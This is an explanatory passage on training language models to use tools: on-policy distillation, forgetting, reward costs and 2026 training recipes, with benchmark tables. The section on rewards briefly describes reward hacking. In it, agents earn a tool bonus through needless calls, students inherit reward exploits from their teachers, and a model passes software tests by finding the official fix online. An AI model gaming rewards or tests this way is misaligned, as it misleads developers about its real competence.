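Distillation on one kind of task can change how a model uses tools on others. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled several specialist teachers, each trained with RL, into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Students could use a Python interpreter on the mathematics test, but one teacher had specialised in solving problems without one.

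| Tasks used for distillation | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, attempts with a tool call | τ²-bench, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 70.4 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics without tools | 38.0 | 14.4 | – |
| Mathematics with Python | 52.4 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| Simulated household tasks | 38.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

The student taught by the teacher that worked without tools became much more accurate but mostly stopped using Python. The student taught by the Python specialist scored 14 points higher than the first student on the same test. The teachers also differed in other ways, but the result suggests how much accuracy a student can lose by adopting a teacher's preference that suits a different setting.

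After household training, the student lost almost all of its ability to serve customers. On τ²-bench, it would ask for a customer's user ID and, in the same turn, call the lookup tool with an example ID copied from the schema. In 55.8% of its attempts, it made at least one call that depended on information or permission it had just requested. The household teacher rarely did this and solved 46.0% of the tasks, so the student had not copied the fault from it. Distillation had corrected the student only in the household simulator, where the software responds to every action immediately and the student never has to wait for a person.

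Adding τ²-bench tasks and their teacher to the training mix raised the score to 68.9% and eliminated these premature calls. Kong and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no new tasks. They compared the teacher's probabilities before and after its own RL and ignored the 5% of tokens for which RL had lowered the probability most, or raised it least. This raised the τ²-bench score from 11.5% to 29.9%, still well below the untrained student's score.

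On-policy distillation repairs one of the three premises behind imitation, coverage, and only for the kinds of task in the training mix. It doesn't repair the information premise. If the teacher has the kettle's voltage and the student doesn't, the teacher might assign a search a probability of 5% while the student assigns it 60%. The search then gets an advantage of −2.5, and training discourages a call the student needs. Teachers with privileged information have the same problem. *ToolOPD* (2026) describes one such method, TurnSight, as scoring the student's turns with a teacher that has already received the tools' results.

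The trade-off premise also remains, because the student inherits the teacher's compromises. LMSYS (2026) used this deliberately to pass on a teacher's shorter reasoning through distillation, with no task reward, and the student maintained its performance. A developer who wants fewer paid searches could do the same using a teacher trained on the right price per search, but would have to change the teacher before the student whenever that price changed.

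A teacher's fit with the student matters more than its score. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered.

### Forgetting

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less under on-policy RL than under off-policy training. This is probably because RL can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes, so it tends to find solutions close to where the model started, while SFT pulls the model towards whatever the demonstrator wrote. Chauhan and colleagues' results on tool-call arguments in the wrong language fit this pattern, since SFT harmed performance on English mathematics far more than GRPO did.

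Using the model's own outputs as SFT data doesn't fully prevent forgetting. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered answers, the model got worse at following instructions. The lab attributes this to small differences between each batch and the model's true probabilities. The first updates change the model, so the remaining answers no longer match its distribution. Filtered SFT may have the same problem, because it often samples its data only once.

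On-policy distillation can restore lost behaviour if the developer keeps the earlier model as a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then distilled the original model back into it using general chat prompts.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 18% | 85% |
| SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
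| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The shop's equivalent would be SFT on its tools and policies, then distillation from the original model on ordinary conversations. No one has to write new demonstrations for the second step.

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, RL nearly eliminated a model's ability to decline when it had no suitable tool. On-policy training limits how much a model changes in general, but it doesn't protect a behaviour that the reward penalises.

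### The expense and the loopholes of rewards

RL for tool use takes a lot of time and compute, partly because each attempt requires running the tools. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a 314-billion-parameter open model, describes terminal tasks where each attempt runs in its own isolated environment and may take 100 turns and an hour. Before training, the developers had the model attempt every candidate task four to eight times and removed those it never solved or solved too reliably.

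Each reward also needs a safeguard against being earned in unintended ways. *ImagineAgent* gives a bonus for using a tool only if the answer is at least partly right, since otherwise the agent could earn it with any valid call. But a needless call alongside a good answer still earns the bonus, so the reward encourages unnecessary tool use.

Motif 3's abstention reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining and 0 for a wrong one. The developers also give unfinished answers 0, because these might otherwise be counted as declining. If we ignore partial answers, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model is more than one-third sure. Training on this scale should therefore still produce a model that answers many questions it will probably get wrong. Where wrong answers do more harm, developers would have to raise the reward for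 declining.

Filtered SFT needs similar safeguards. For software tasks, Motif Technologies kept only trajectories that passed the tests, then removed those in which the model had found the official fix online. In on-policy distillation, the student can learn reward exploits from a teacher that learned them in its own training, even though distillation has no separate reward to exploit.

### Current recipes

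Three open recipes from 2026 divide the work in different ways.

| Recipe | What demonstrations teach | What rewards teach | Final stage | Evidence for the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3, 314B | Complete tool-use trajectories, corrected mistakes, software engineering | Terminal work, office documents, abstention, mathematics, science and code, chat | On-policy distillation from seven teachers | Scores for the finished model |
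| *STAR*, 0.6B–4B | Call format, choice of tool, declining when no tool fits | Closeness to a reference call | RL | Comparisons of each stage, alone and combined |
| *ImagineAgent*, images | How to reason about an image and call tools | Correct descriptions, format, successful tool use | RL | Early runs without SFT, in which tool calls faded |

Motif 3's training begins with SFT on a broad data mixture. To teach it to recover from mistakes, its developers trained a preliminary model, looked for the decisions that made its attempts fail, and generated corrected actions for similar situations. They then restarted training from the pretrained model, so the errors came from a model closely related to the final one.

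Seven specialists start from the resulting SFT model. Six are trained with GRPO, and the software engineering specialist is trained with more SFT. The office-work specialist learns from preferences without DPO. A judge compares each of its documents with a reference, seeing the pair in both orders, and the result becomes the reward. Finally, the general SFT model attempts tasks from every field and learns from the relevant specialist's probabilities, without rewards.

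This design avoids one of distillation's weaknesses. When a model should decline a factual question depends on what it knows, and here the teacher and student come from the same SFT model and know much the same things, so the teacher's judgement of when to decline should suit the student. The design does less to limit tool calls. The reward for terminal tasks depends only on the outcome, and overuse tends to grow when there is no penalty for calls. Motif 3 does well on benchmarks, scoring 94.7% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 74.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Those scores compare the finished model with other companies' models, so they can't show whether dividing the training this way works better than a simpler approach.

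*STAR* provides that kind of evidence for very small models. It first improves an 8-billion-parameter teacher with RL, then distils it into a student using forward KL plus a penalty on tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability. Finally, it applies RL to the student. The table shows overall scores for the 0.6-billion-parameter student.

| Training | BFCL version 3 | ACEBench |
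|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 27.2 |
| SFT on the calls alone | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning and calls | 47.6 | 28.7 |
| Distillation | 49.8 | 39.0 |
| RL | 49.4 | 39.3 |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning and calls, then RL | 50.4 | 38.9 |
| Distillation, then RL | 51.7 | 53.0 |

In *STAR*, combining distillation with RL improved ACEBench scores about twice as much as using either alone. Using distillation instead of SFT before RL added 14 points on ACEBench but only 1.3 on BFCL. Larger student models benefited less. The full recipe raised Qwen3-4B's scores by only 1.9 points on BFCL and 2.3 on ACEBench, because that model could already make most of the calls these benchmarks test before training.
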